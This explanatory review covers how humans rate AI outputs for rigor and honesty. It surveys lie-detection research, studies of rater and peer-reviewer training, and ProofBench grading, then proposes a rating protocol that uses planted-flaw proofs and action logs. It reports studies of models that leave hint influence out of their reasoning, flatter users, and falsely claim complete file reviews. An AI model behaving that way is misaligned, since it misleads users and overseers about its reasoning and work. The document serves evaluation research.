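A reader who knows the subject can judge the rigor of an argument mostly from the text. Honesty also depends on what the model knew or did. If two models write "I also tested the first million cases" and only one ran the test, their answers can be identical but not equally honest. A rater who has only the text can judge whether it looks candid, for example because it admits its limits, but a model can admit some limits and hide others. Training on such ratings would reward looking candid, much as training on approval taught a model to support wrong answers with invented quotations.

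People are also poor at telling when other people lie. *Accuracy of Deception Judgments* (Bond and DePaulo, 2006) combined the results of 206 reports in which people without special training or aids tried to tell lies from truths. On average, they correctly identified 47 percent of lies and 61 percent of truths, or 54 percent overall, where guessing would give 50. They mistook the other 39 percent of truths for lies, which gives a d-prime of about 0.2, so they could barely tell the two apart. Most people leaned toward believing what they heard.

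The result applies only loosely to AI outputs. Many of those judges could see or hear the speaker, so they could be misled by a face or voice, which isn't a risk when rating text. Raters of AI outputs can also look up facts, which the judges of short recorded statements usually couldn't. But neither difference helps raters judge a claim about what the model itself did.

### Reasoning traces that leave out a hint

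Researchers can create a hidden fact about a model's reasoning by adding a hint to a question. They ask a multiple-choice question without the hint, then ask it again with a hint such as a note that an expert favors answer B. If the model switches to B, the hint very probably caused the switch. They then check the reasoning trace for an acknowledgment that the hint influenced the answer.

A model's stated reasoning often omits cues that changed its answer. Turpin, Michael and colleagues (2023) found this in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) tested six kinds of hint in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. When a hint changed the answer, the reasoning trace disclosed its use 25 percent of the time for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39 percent of the time for DeepSeek-R1. Traces that did not disclose the hint were longer than those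 that did, so raters who take length as a sign of openness will tend to misjudge them.

*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) tested 12 models with downloadable weights on 498 questions, using the same six kinds of hint. The share of traces that acknowledged a hint that had influenced the answer ranged from 39.7 percent for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9 percent for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. The share was lowest for hints that appealed to consistency (35.5 percent) and hints that invited the model to agree with the user (53.9 percent).

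In a keyword count, acknowledgments appeared in about 87.5 percent of the private reasoning but only 28.6 percent of the final answers. Young takes this to mean that models recognize the influence and suppress it. That may be so, but a final answer is usually short and leaves out most of the reasoning, and a model can mention a hint in its reasoning without acknowledging that it relied on it. Either way, a rater who reads only the final answer will usually not learn about the hint.

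Deciding whether a trace admits something is itself a rating, and not a very reliable one. Young earlier applied three automatic methods to the same 10,276 cases in which a hint had changed the answer. The methods' overall admission rates differed by up to 12.9 percentage points, and for hints that invited agreement with the user, kappa between methods was as low as 0.06. The experiment establishes that the hint changed the answer, but the admission rate still depends on who or what reads the trace.

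Even when a trace mentions the hint, the other reasons it gives may not be an honest account of how the model reached its answer. Du and colleagues gave a small Qwen model 100 personal stories and asked whether the writer was in the wrong. The model gave the answer suggested by the hint 37 percent of the time without the hint and 95 percent of the time with it. The share of traces with at least one step that measurably affected the answer fell from 58 percent without the hint to 15 percent with it.

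### How people rate flattering answers

A flattering answer can please a rater because it is less honest. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) analyzed existing comparisons of AI answers and found that people were more likely to prefer an answer that matched the user's views. In a separate test, people sometimes preferred a well-written answer that endorsed a false belief to one that corrected it.

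Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, ran two experiments with about 1,600 people on personal conflicts. Participants rated flattering responses higher in quality and placed more trust in the model that gave them.

These studies asked raters which answer was better or how good an answer was. They show that an overall score can reward flattery, but raters who enjoy a flattering answer might still mark it down on a separate scale for honesty. Testing that would require knowing how the model answers when there is no user to flatter. For example, a researcher could have a model assess the same essay twice, presented once as the user's own work and once as a stranger's. If the model praises the essay only when it is presented as the user's, the two assessments can't both be honest, and the researcher could check whether raters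 who see only the flattering one give it a lower score for honesty.

### What could serve as the standard for honesty

No single record can settle every question about honesty, because a model can misstate several kinds of thing.

| What the model states | Independent evidence | Main weakness |
| --- | --- | --- |
| What it did, such as running a test | A log of its actions, recorded by other software | It doesn't cover calculations that the model does internally |
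| Why it gave an answer | Reruns with a hint removed, or from different steps | They show what had an influence, not whether the model could have known |
| How sure it is | The share of its answers at that level of confidence that are right | It takes many answers, so it can't settle a single case |
| What it believes | Its answers to the same question in other settings | The answers may change with the wording |

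Action logs are the strongest of these. If a model claims to have tested a million cases and the log contains no such run, the claim is false. Raters would only have to compare the claim with the log, without guessing at the model's motives, and they tend to agree on tasks of that kind.

A model's beliefs are the hardest to check. Young cites research in which language models could often predict whether they would answer a question correctly, so there is at least something for their statements to match or misrepresent. But if a model gives one answer to a skeptical user and another to a friendly one, the transcripts alone don't show which answer, if either, it believes. Researchers could look for the belief in the model's internal activity, but they would first have to validate that method on cases where they already know what the model believes. Even then, the method could fail on new cases,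 as the detector for flawed programs did when the flaws weren't deliberate.

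## Trials of rater training

Raters of AI outputs often get training before they start, such as the 90 minutes the three psychiatrists spent on their scales. "Training" can mean at least four activities, which should improve different things.

| Training | What raters do | What it should mainly improve |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Explaining the rubric | Read or hear what each attribute and score means | Agreement and separation, if the definitions were unclear |
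| Practice with feedback | Score reference samples and then see the agreed scores | Discrimination, repeatability and severity |
| Discussion | Compare scores and argue until they agree | Agreement |
| Teaching the subject | Learn the algebra, statistics or medicine that an argument uses | Discrimination and validity |

*Teaching raters to see*, a paper on assessing health professionals, divides a rater's work into recognizing what matters, interpreting it against the rubric and turning the interpretation into a score. If a rater doesn't notice that a proof leaves out a case, teaching them how many points to deduct for a missing case won't help.

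Explaining the rubric takes the least effort of the four methods, but it may not be enough. In *Does Benchmarking of Rating Scales Improve Ratings of Search Performance*, search dog handlers got a written list of benchmarks for their rating scales. The paper concludes that the list alone was not enough for at least some of them, who might have benefited from seeing and discussing examples.

### Peer reviewers and papers with planted errors

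The closest test of whether short training helps people spot weak reasoning is *Effects of training on quality of peer review* (Schroter, Black and colleagues, 2004), a study of reviewers for the BMJ, a medical journal. The researchers put nine major and five minor errors into each of three published reports of randomized trials. They randomly assigned about 600 reviewers who had agreed to take part to a full-day workshop on appraising trials, a package of similar material to study at home, or no training. Everyone got the first report before the training, the second two to three months after it, and the third about six months later.

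| Average number of major errors found, out of 9 | Home study | Workshop | No training |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Second paper | 3.14 | 2.96 | 2.13 |
| Third paper | 3.37 | 3.18 | 2.71 |

In a trial by Schroter and colleagues, training helped reviewers find about one more error in the second paper they reviewed, but they still missed about two thirds of the major errors. On the third paper, the differences were no longer statistically significant once the researchers adjusted for earlier performance and for making several comparisons.

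The gap narrowed because the untrained reviewers improved more, perhaps through practice, and not because the trained reviewers got worse. Cochrane's *What are the benefits of training peer reviewers?*, a 2023 review of ten randomized trials, gives averages of 3.25 errors found with training and 2.7 without, with a 95 percent interval of 0.20 to 0.90 for the difference. These figures match the BMJ trial's results for its third paper when the two trained groups are combined, so a small benefit probably lasted. Cochrane rates the certainty of this evidence as low.

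Training also made reviewers harsher. On the second paper, 92 percent of the home-study group and 84 percent of the workshop group recommended rejection, compared with 76 percent of the untrained group. All three papers were badly flawed, so rejection was the right answer, but a reviewer who had learned only to reject more papers would also have looked better. On the third paper, the home-study group still rejected more often than the untrained group (91 versus 74 percent), although its lead in finding errors had shrunk. A trial that included sound papers could have shown whether trained reviewers rejected more of those too.

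Error counts are harder to inflate than rejections, because a reviewer has to name each error. But the counts may understate how many errors reviewers can find, since some reviewers probably stopped looking once they had found enough to reject the paper.

*What errors do peer reviewers detect* (Schroter, Black and colleagues, 2008), a later analysis of the same trial, reports that reviewers most often caught biased randomization, an unfair way of assigning patients to treatments. More than 60 percent of reviewers who rejected a paper mentioned this error, compared with fewer than 40 percent of those who didn't reject it. Reviewers were especially likely to miss errors about the study's context.

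Two editors also rated each review for quality. On the second paper, the home-study group scored 0.29 points higher than the untrained group on a five-point scale, less than the 0.4 points the researchers had decided in advance would matter to a journal. The editors' ratings had an ICC of 0.65, while two researchers' counts of the planted errors in each review had an ICC of 0.91. As with ratings of AI outputs, people agreed more closely on a specific question than on overall quality.

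Of the 141 workshop participants who answered the question, 81 percent expected the training to improve their reviews. A developer who asks raters whether their training was useful may therefore get a misleading answer.

There is even less evidence on whether training makes reviewers agree. Cochrane is unsure whether a video course affected agreement among 75 grant reviewers, and found that individual feedback on scoring may have had little or no effect among 41 others. *What works for peer review and decision-making in research funding* describes the first randomized trial of this question, by Sattler and colleagues, in which reviewers scored summaries instead of full proposals. Reviewers may agree more easily on a summary because it contains less for them to overlook.

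None of these trials taught reviewers a subject in depth. *Problems with Peer Review Shine a Light on Gaps in Scientific Training* reports that editors give higher ratings to reviews by people with a background in statistics or epidemiology. Those reviewers chose their own training, so they may also differ from others in ability or interest. Still, the finding is consistent with research mathematicians being much better than undergraduates at spotting flawed short proofs.

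### Practice and feedback in job appraisal

Job appraisal has a large body of research on rater training, much of it on a method called frame-of-reference training. A trainer defines each attribute and describes behavior that would earn a high or low score. The trainees then watch a recording of someone at work, score the person's work and compare their scores. Finally, the trainer tells them the agreed scores and the reasons for them.

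Roch, Woehr and colleagues (2012), in *Rater training revisited*, combined studies of this method and found that it makes ratings more accurate. The largest gains were in differential accuracy and behavioral accuracy. Borman's differential accuracy measures how closely a rater's scores for an attribute follow the correct scores from one person to the next, so a rater who is always a point too harsh can still do well on it. Behavioral accuracy concerns what the person being rated did.

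The "correct" scores in this research usually come from experts who watched the same recordings and agreed on a score. Differential accuracy is therefore a kind of agreement with experts, so trainees who adopt the experts' mistakes will seem to improve.

Behavioral accuracy is a better test because the recording shows which behaviors occurred. *Does effectiveness in performance appraisal improve with rater training?* describes tests in which raters pick out those behaviors from a list. It also describes training in observation, such as keeping notes or a diary. An earlier meta-analysis by Woehr and Huffcutt found that this training raised rating accuracy by 0.77 standard deviations and observation accuracy by 0.49, though few studies have tested it and one was inconclusive. Someone training raters of proofs could test them the same way, by having them put a proof away and then asking which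 cases it covered.

Frame-of-reference training combines explanation, practice and feedback, so its overall effect doesn't show which part works. *Rater training* reports an experiment that separated these parts and used a more rigorous control group than earlier studies had. Practice at rating improved accuracy, and feedback on the practice ratings improved it further. What the trainer taught about rating accurately made trainees agree more but did not make them more accurate than the control group.

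This experiment is direct evidence that training can teach raters to agree without teaching them to judge better. It is only one study, in a field where the standard of accuracy is often expert opinion, so the result may not carry over to arguments. But it is a good reason not to treat a rise in kappa after a briefing as proof that the briefing worked.

### Learning to detect lies

Lie-detection research has a firmer standard for scoring accuracy, because the researcher usually knows which statements are lies. *Does Training Improve the Detection of Deception?* (Hauch, Sporer and colleagues, 2016) combined 30 studies that compared trained people with a control group. Training improved overall accuracy by 0.33 standard deviations, a small to medium effect. In the 11 studies that reported lies and truths separately, it improved accuracy by 0.42 standard deviations on lies but only 0.06 on truths.

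Training probably made people somewhat better at telling lies from truths, because they caught more lies without disbelieving more truths. If it had only made them more suspicious, their accuracy on truths would have fallen. The improvement depended on what people had learned to look for. When the training taught signs of truthfulness, only accuracy on truths improved.

Untrained people correctly identify an average of 47 percent of lies and 61 percent of truths. If training hypothetically raised the figure for lies to 55 percent and left the figure for truths unchanged, d-prime would double from 0.2 to 0.4. People would still mistake 45 percent of lies for truths.

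Some training teaches people to look for the wrong thing. In *A test of the micro-expressions training tool*, Jordan, Brimbal and colleagues randomly assigned 90 people to training in recognizing very brief facial expressions, a bogus course or no training. The first group did no better at judging whether people in videos were telling the truth. The bogus course was useful because people may try harder or feel more confident after any training.

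*Does Training Improve the Detection of Deception?* reports that training had larger effects when it taught people to examine the content of what someone said. This is mildly encouraging for raters of AI outputs, who have only the text. But a model's account of its own reasoning may not contain the clues found in a person's account of an event.

### Severity, consistency and a qualifying standard

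In a 1998 study of English placement essays at UCLA, Sara Weigle compared eight experienced raters with eight inexperienced ones before and after training. At first, the inexperienced raters were harsher and less consistent. After training, the two groups differed less and most raters were more consistent, but raters still differed significantly in severity. Weigle concluded that training does more to make each rater's scores predictable than to make different raters give the same score.

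That may be enough for ranking models, but not for applying a pass mark.

Some researchers don't let trainees score real material until they have passed a test. One example is the coding of integrative complexity, which measures how far a text recognizes different sides of an issue and how well it connects them. Psychologists have used it to study political speeches and diplomatic messages. The scoring manual that Baker-Brown, Suedfeld, Tetlock and others published in 1992 has a scale from 1 to 7, which a town's plan for a bypass can illustrate:

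| Score | What the passage does | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Takes one view | The town needs a bypass because the traffic is terrible. |
| 3 | Recognizes more than one view | A bypass would cut traffic, but the shops would lose customers. |
| 5 | Explains how the views are connected | The more traffic the bypass takes away, the more trade the shops lose, so the town has to weigh one against the other. |
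| 7 | Fits the connections into a larger framework | The passage sets out a general account of how towns grow and uses it to explain these trade-offs and others. |

The even scores are for passages that fall between two levels. A scorer first decides whether a passage can be scored. A bare description, for instance, can't be, because it takes no view. The scorer then looks for different views and, if there are any, for connections between them. Whether the scorer agrees with the passage shouldn't affect the score.

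Trainees study the manual, practice on passages that experts have already scored, and then score a test set. To qualify, they usually need a correlation of at least 0.85 with an expert's scores, which is much higher than the correlation of 0.49 between the graders of first-year mathematics. Trainees who meet this standard have learned to score one aspect of an argument's structure much as an expert does.

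A correlation doesn't measure how harshly a trainee scores, though, so one who scored every passage one point too low would still qualify. Integrative complexity is also different from rigor. A flawless proof that n² + n is always even would probably get a 1 because it presents only one view, while a confused essay could get a 5 for connecting two false claims.

### Three annotators and AI-written Korean essays

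In *From Intuition to Calibrated Judgment*, Park and Han (2026) used explanation, practice, feedback and discussion to train three advanced undergraduates in Korean language and literature. The students judged whether a person or a language model had written each of a set of school essays.

In the first round, the annotators relied on intuition. Park and Han then told them the right answers and which of four models had written each AI essay. The annotators helped design a 100-point rubric based on national writing standards and their own mistakes. In the second round, they scored new essays on the rubric and justified each verdict in writing. They then saw the answers again and judged a final set of essays, all at elementary school level, without filling in the rubric.

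| | First round | Second round | Third round |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Essays | 30 | 30 | 10 |
| Accuracy of the majority vote | 0.60 | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| AI essays caught | 12 of 24 | 22 of 24 | 8 of 8 |
| Human essays labeled as AI | 0 of 6 | 1 of 6 | 0 of 2 |
| Unanimous verdicts | 5 | 18 | 9 |
| Fleiss' kappa | −0.09 | 0.24 | 0.82 |

Accuracy rose from 0.60 to 0.90 between the first two rounds, while kappa rose only to 0.24. In the third round, which had ten essays, kappa was 0.82 and would have been 1 except for one response by one annotator.

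Accuracy is misleading here because 80 percent of the essays were AI-written. Always answering "AI" would have scored 0.80, better than the panel in the first round and only three essays worse than in the second. In the first round, the panel was right about all 12 essays it labeled as AI-written. Picking 12 at random would achieve that only about 3 percent of the time, so the panel wasn't simply guessing.

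At first, the annotators' mistakes were mostly AI-written essays that they judged to be human. Park and Han think that polished writing misled them. They argue that training corrected this specific mistake and didn't just make the annotators more suspicious, because false alarms hardly increased.

The panel's d-prime, after a standard correction for small samples, rose from about 1.5 to 2.1, so the panel may well have become better at telling the essays apart, but that is hard to establish with only six human essays per round. If its d-prime had stayed at 1.5 and it had only become more inclined to answer "AI", correctly labeling 22 of the 24 AI essays would have meant mislabeling about three of the six human ones. The panel mislabeled one, but even with an unchanged d-prime it would mislabel one or none by luck about one time in seven.

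The annotators also had a reason to answer "AI" more often. Park and Han didn't tell them the mix of essays in the second round, but they had learned from the first round's correct answers that 24 of its 30 essays were AI-written. In the second round, the majority vote labeled 23 of 30 essays as AI-written.

The annotators' first-round judgments suggest that they learned more than the mix. They often seemed to notice similar features but took them as evidence for opposite verdicts, like the beer panelist who told the samples apart every time but ranked them in reverse. Seeing the right answers can correct such a reversal quickly, since the rater already perceives the difference.

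The trial had no control group, so it doesn't show how the annotators would have done after more practice without a rubric, or with the answers alone. Park and Han acknowledge that they can't separate these effects. The same four models wrote the AI essays in every round, and the annotators may have learned those models' habits. Three annotators with similar backgrounds are also too few to show how well the training would work for others.

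Spotting an AI author is also different from judging reasoning. After training, the annotators looked at optional commas, word spacing, and phrases that read like translations, none of which affects whether an argument is sound. Three LLM judges did the first-round task without a rubric or training and were right 90 to 97 percent of the time.

### How the ProofBench graders prepared

In *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs*, Ma, Cojocaru and colleagues (2025) prepared people to grade actual reasoning but didn't test the effect of the preparation. They built ProofBench from 435 AI-written proofs for 145 competition problems. Five experts with experience at the level of national olympiads or the Putnam, a North American university competition, graded the proofs from 0 to 7.

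Each problem had a marking scheme that listed how many points each step was worth and which faults lost points. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote the schemes from reference solutions, and the experts judged about 85 percent of them reasonable. The graders could give credit for a valid proof that used a different approach. Before the main grading, they went through a calibration phase to align their judgments and settle rules for unusual cases.

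More than one expert graded 41 percent of the proofs in ProofBench, and their scores were within one point of each other 87.5 percent of the time before they discussed their disagreements to resolve them. Graders of research-level proofs for IMProofBench agreed about as closely, but on a scale with only four scores. Random scores would be within one point of each other 62.5 percent of the time on that scale and 34 percent of the time on ProofBench's. ProofBench's result is therefore probably better, though most of its proofs scored low, which makes agreement by chance more likely.

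The marking schemes, the calibration and the experts' skill could all have contributed. Measuring the effect of the calibration would have required the experts to grade proofs both before and after it.

In a controlled comparison, Ma and colleagues had LLM judges grade the same proofs with and without the marking scheme. Giving a judge the scheme resembles explaining the rubric to a person.

| Judge | Average excess over the experts' scores, without → with the scheme | Match with the experts' ranking, without → with the scheme |
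| --- | --- | --- |
| o3 | 0.92 → −0.38 | 0.44 → 0.48 |
| GPT-5 | 1.03 → −0.18 | 0.40 → 0.54 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 2.58 → 0.42 | 0.10 → 0.45 |

The right-hand column gives Kendall's tau, which is 1 if two rankings are the same and around 0 if they are unrelated. The scheme mainly corrected o3's leniency and hardly changed its ranking of the proofs. DeepSeek-R1 became less lenient and much better at ranking them.

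Giving DeepSeek-R1 only a correct solution lowered its average error slightly, from 2.84 to 2.74 points, compared with 1.30 when it had the scheme. It seems to have needed instructions on what to give credit for more than it needed the answer. But the experts had used the same schemes, so a judge that followed a scheme closely would have matched them better even where the scheme was wrong. These are 2025 models, and stronger ones may need less help.

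### Agreeing more or seeing more

To tell whether raters have learned to see flaws or only to agree, a researcher needs outputs with known flaws and sound outputs to go with them. Suppose raters judge 50 proofs with a planted gap and 50 without one. Before training, each rater flags half of the flawed proofs and 20 percent of the sound ones. The training could turn out in several ways:

| | Flawed proofs flagged | Sound proofs flagged | d-prime | Kappa between raters |
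| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before training | 50% | 20% | 0.8 | 0.10 |
| Raters see more gaps | 70% | 20% | 1.4 | 0.25 |
| Raters become more suspicious | 70% | 38% | 0.8 | 0.10 |
| Raters learn the same shortcut | 50% | 20% | 0.8 | Close to 1 |

The first three kappas assume that raters make their mistakes independently. The shortcut might be to flag every proof that contains the word "clearly", which would catch some gaps but also flag some sound proofs. Kappa is by far the highest for this outcome, even though the raters are no better at finding gaps than before. The share of flawed proofs flagged can't distinguish raters who are better at finding gaps from those who are just more inclined to flag proofs, and the rejection rates in the BMJ trial have the same problem. Only d-prime identifies the raters who are better at finding gaps.

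The comparison also needs a control group that scores the same proofs without the training, because the BMJ's untrained reviewers found more errors in the third paper than in the second. Some of the test flaws should be of kinds the training didn't cover, because a rater who has practiced only on proofs with a missing case may learn to check for missing cases and still accept a circular step.

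## A protocol for rating rigor and honesty

A developer has trained a new model and wants to know whether its arguments are less rigorous than the old model's. Both models have written short proofs for the same first-year mathematics problems, and 12 people will rate the proofs. We inferred the protocol below from the evidence. Researchers have tried most of its steps one at a time, but we don't know how well they work together.

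### Turning rigor into questions

The developer replaces a single score for rigor with three questions about faults that a rater can point to on the page.

| Question | Counts as a fault | Doesn't count |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Is there an unsupported step? | "n² + n is even for the first four numbers, so it is always even" | Using the fact that one of two neighboring whole numbers is even |
| Is a case missing? | A proof about every n that only covers even n | Saying that the odd case works the same way, if it does |
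| Is a claim stronger than its support? | "These checks leave no room for doubt" | "I expect the pattern to hold" |

For each question, raters answer 0 for no fault, 1 for a gap that a first-year student could fill with one line, or 2 for a gap that leaves the conclusion unproved. They also quote the faulty passage. The protocol defines these levels because graders often see the same gap but disagree about how serious it is.

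The last column lists the shortcuts raters should accept. *The Open Proof Corpus* (2025) similarly defined how many omissions and mistakes a correct proof could contain, to keep its judges from being too strict. Without such a rule, raters apply their own standards. In *When LLMs Help -- and Hurt -- Teaching Assistants in Proof-Based Courses* (2026), graduate and undergraduate assistants agreed on 87 percent of their ratings of solution quality, but an LLM agreed with them on only 63 to 67 percent. One reason was that the LLM marked students down for skipping steps the course allowed them to skip.

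The wording needs testing before the main grading. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026) reports that the team behind MathArena, a site that tests models on mathematics, revised most of its rubrics by hand and still found that small phrasing problems misled LLM judges. Ma and colleagues had two experts score 108 proofs separately, discuss their disagreements and refine the grading rules before the main grading. The developer could do the same with about 100 proofs.

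### Making the reference samples

The panel needs proofs with known faults for screening, practice and later checks. Ospanov, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?*, made such proofs by taking correct solutions to olympiad problems, choosing a target grade from 0 to 7 for each, and inserting errors to bring the solution down to that grade. Two experts gave the same grade to 58 percent of the 48 resulting proofs and were within one point of each other on 85 percent.

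They also had a language model make samples this way. When experts graded 50 of them, 83 percent of the grades were within one point of the intended grade. The rest, about one in six, were off by more than a point, so people should check each sample before the panel uses it.

Our developer takes 60 sound proofs, 30 from each model, and makes two flawed versions of each proof, one with a level-1 gap and one with a level-2 gap. Some flawed versions are well written and some sound ones are clumsy, so raters can't rely on polish.

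Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) describe a useful check for planted flaws in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*. They hid defects in collections of files, then confirmed that a model reading only the relevant files reported each defect and stopped reporting it once they removed it. The developer can run the same check by showing a mathematician each altered step and then the repaired one. If the mathematician objects to both, the sample has another fault or the definition is unclear.

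### Screening and training the raters

Candidates first take a test in the subject, because a few hours of practice at scoring won't teach them the algebra they need. They then judge 20 flawed and 20 sound proofs. One candidate flags 18 of the flawed proofs and 14 of the sound ones, while another flags 14 flawed and 4 sound. The second candidate has the higher d-prime (1.4 versus 0.8) and would make the better rater, even though the first catches more flaws. With so few proofs, each d-prime has a margin of error of about 0.9, so this second test can only rule out people who clearly can't do the task.

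Training should probably take at least ten hours, and even that may not be enough. In earlier studies, people who rated counseling sessions had 39 to 40 hours of training and still agreed only fairly well on some dimensions, according to *Distinct Profiles of Run-to-Run Score Reliability and Expert-Panel Alignment* (Kiuchi, Fujimoto et al., 2025).

Raters practice on reference samples and see the right answer after each one. That answer is based on the known flaw in the sample rather than the panel's majority view, because otherwise raters might only learn to agree with each other. At the end, they take another test on new proofs, including some with a kind of flaw they haven't practiced on.

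### Scoring the proofs

Raters work alone and answer one of the three questions per session. Each score sheet has a comment box for anything else they notice, so that they don't record a different fault under the question they are answering. They can decline to judge a proof they don't understand.

Raters shouldn't know which model wrote a proof. Schmitt and colleagues gave the models aliases, shuffled the aliases differently for each grader, and revealed the real names only after the grader had marked every answer to a question. Kiuchi and colleagues called their three types of AI counselor Moon, Star and Sun, but kept the same names throughout, so an expert who liked Moon in one session could have favored it in the next. Our raters see one proof at a time, with no name. Afterwards, the developer asks them to guess which model wrote each of a few proofs. If they are right much more than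 half the time, they can recognize the models by their style.

Length is harder to deal with. If the new model writes longer proofs, raters who like long proofs will favor it. The MathArena team had a language model rewrite each proof in a standard format and cut obvious redundancies before grading. This removes some differences in style, but it could also repair a flaw unnoticed, as ChatGPT did when it translated a bad proof into Lean.

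It is safer to leave the text unedited and compare the models twice, once on all the proofs and once on problems where their proofs are about equally long. Both results matter because longer proofs have more steps that can go wrong, so length alone may make a model's proofs less rigorous.

### Repeats, drift and rules for removing raters

About one proof in ten comes back to the same rater after at least two weeks, with its variables renamed to make it harder to recognize. Another one in ten is a reference sample that looks like any other proof. Each batch contains equal numbers of proofs from the two models in random order, so if the panel grows stricter over time, it does so for both models.

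The developer writes the rules for retraining and removing raters before scoring starts. For example, a rater who catches fewer than half of the planted flaws in their last 40 reference samples, or flags more than a third of the sound samples, stops scoring and goes back to practice. If this happens again, the rater leaves the panel and the developer discards their scores since the last check they passed. The exact limits are a matter of judgment, but a developer who chose them after seeing the results could drop the raters who thought the new model was worse.

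Disagreeing with the panel is not grounds for removal. If only one rater reports a level-2 gap, a specialist looks at the passage that rater quoted.

### Giving raters the record for honesty

Raters can answer the three questions about rigor from the proof itself. The developer also gives them the model's tool calls, the results, and the sources it opened so that they can rate honesty.

Smyth and colleagues asked 12 models to review collections of files, including a set of mathematical proofs. In 68 percent of 1,140 runs, the model left at least one file completely unread. Of the reports on these incomplete reviews, 53 percent claimed that the review was complete and another 27 percent didn't mention the gap. Someone who read only those reports couldn't have known that files had been skipped. The LLM judge that classified the reports only had to compare each one with a list of the files the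 model had read, which was compiled automatically from the model's tool calls.

Honesty also needs its own score because a model can do worse work and report it honestly. Models that admitted they hadn't read everything missed 77 percent of the planted defects, compared with 58 percent for those that falsely claimed a complete review.

Raters need a rule for telling a dishonest claim from an honest mistake. *Trilemma* (2026), a study of AI agents under pressure to mislead colleagues, counts a claim as false only if it contradicts something the agent had already read. Suppose the new model writes "I checked every n up to 10,000", and its program did run that far but had a bug the model never saw. Under this rule, the claim is mistaken but not dishonest.

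Some problems don't show up even in a full log. *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (2026) gives its LLM judge a sandbox for rerunning calculations that take little compute, because recalculating a number may be the only way to find errors such as a wrong unit. Human raters could use the same kind of sandbox to check claims that look suspicious.

### How many raters an average needs

The formula behind the panel sizes for the psychiatrists is the Spearman-Brown formula. Solved for the number of raters k, it gives the panel size needed for an average with reliability R when one rater's scores have reliability r:

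k = R × (1 − r) / (r × (1 − R))

For a target of 0.8, this is 4 × (1 − r) / r, rounded up.

| Reliability of one rater | Raters needed for an average with reliability 0.8 |
| --- | --- |
| 0.087 (psychiatrists on boundaries) | 42 |
| 0.2 | 16 |
| 0.295 (psychiatrists on active listening) | 10 |
| 0.5 | 4 |

Better definitions and training can save a lot of money. If they raise the reliability of one rater from 0.2 to 0.5, the average rating from four raters will be as reliable as the average from 16 was before.

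*PainterBench* (2026), which applies the formula to ratings of drawings, notes that a single rater's reliability depends on both the raters and the questions, and is unknown before data collection. Our developer estimates it by having all 12 raters score the same 50 proofs. In one existing set of drawings, creativity ratings had a single-rater reliability of 0.39, and the average of eight ratings reached 0.84. In *SCRIBE* (2026), which collected judgments of meaning from people, a reliability of 0.90 would have required about 14 raters for items shown out of context and 25 to 29 for items shown in context. A figure from one task may therefore be a poor guide to how many raters another needs.

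### What averaging can't fix

Averaging works because independent errors partly cancel out. If each rater's error is typically about 1 point, the average of 16 raters is typically off by about a quarter of a point. But if all 16 also give an extra half point to proofs that sound confident, averaging doesn't remove that half point. If the new model sounds more confident than the old one, a larger panel makes the developer more certain of a wrong result. The formula can't detect this bias, because it counts anything the raters have in common as a real difference between the proofs.

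Narayanan (2026), in *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge*, gives an example in which three experts and five crowdworkers rated the same 1,600 summaries written by 16 systems. For coherence, the experts' average had a reliability of 0.79 and the crowdworkers' 0.83. Both panels would have passed a reliability check, yet their averages correlated at only 0.04.

The choice of panel would also have changed the conclusion about the systems. Differences between systems explained 30 percent of the variation in the experts' average coherence scores, but less than 1 percent of the variation in the crowdworkers'. We don't know that the experts were right, and seeing each other's scores before their second round may have made them look more reliable. Planted flaws would have shown whether each panel noticed the faults it was supposed to.

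An average can also hide two incompatible standards, as it would for psychiatrists A and C. Suppose half the panel accepts "clearly" in place of a routine calculation and gives the proof a 4 out of 5 for rigor, while the other half gives it a 2. The average of 3 looks reliable because a second panel with the same mix of views would also average 3. But if three quarters of the panel were lenient, the average would be 3.5.

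Jafari and colleagues call such averages "arithmetic compromises". The developer should look at how the scores are spread as well as their average. If the scores form two groups, the developer can report the groups separately, or decide whether routine calculations need to be written out and retrain the panel accordingly.

### Comparing two models or judging one proof

A panel can compare two models without having a reliable score for every proof. Say that 20 percent of the old model's proofs and 30 percent of the new model's have a level-2 gap. Each rater flags 70 percent of the flawed proofs and 20 percent of the sound ones. The panel will then flag 30 percent of the old model's proofs and 35 percent of the new model's, so it sees a difference of 5 points when the real one is 10. The developer can correct for this, because the reference samples give the hit rate and the false-alarm rate:

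share really flawed = (share flagged − false-alarm rate) / (hit rate − false-alarm rate)

For the new model, this is (0.35 − 0.20) / (0.70 − 0.20), or 0.30.

The developer could get one verdict on each proof, or get three and use the majority verdict. The table gives the numbers needed for an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference at the 5 percent significance level, if raters make their mistakes independently.

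| | One verdict per proof | Majority of three |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Flawed proofs flagged | 70% | 78% |
| Sound proofs flagged | 20% | 10% |
| Proofs needed from each model | 1,370 | 670 |
| Verdicts needed on each model | 1,370 | 2,010 |
| Flagged proofs from the new model that are really flawed | 60% | 76% |

If proofs are plentiful, one verdict per proof is the more efficient way to compare the models. But one verdict isn't enough to decide whether to rely on a particular proof, and even a majority of three verdicts is wrong about nearly a quarter of the proofs it flags.

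The verdicts should still come from many raters. Stanford AIMS Lab gives this formula for the error in comparing models when every rater scores every item:

error variance = A / items + B / raters + C / (items × raters)

A measures how much the models' relative performance varies from one problem to another, B measures how much raters differ in which model they favor, and C covers everything else. Adding problems doesn't reduce the B term. If two people rated all the proofs and one of them disliked the new model's style, even thousands of proofs wouldn't correct for it.

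The 1,370 proofs may also be too few, since each of the 12 raters judges many proofs with the same habits. *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (2026) found that accounting for such habits raised the best number of raters per item from 9 to 20 on one dataset of toxicity ratings.

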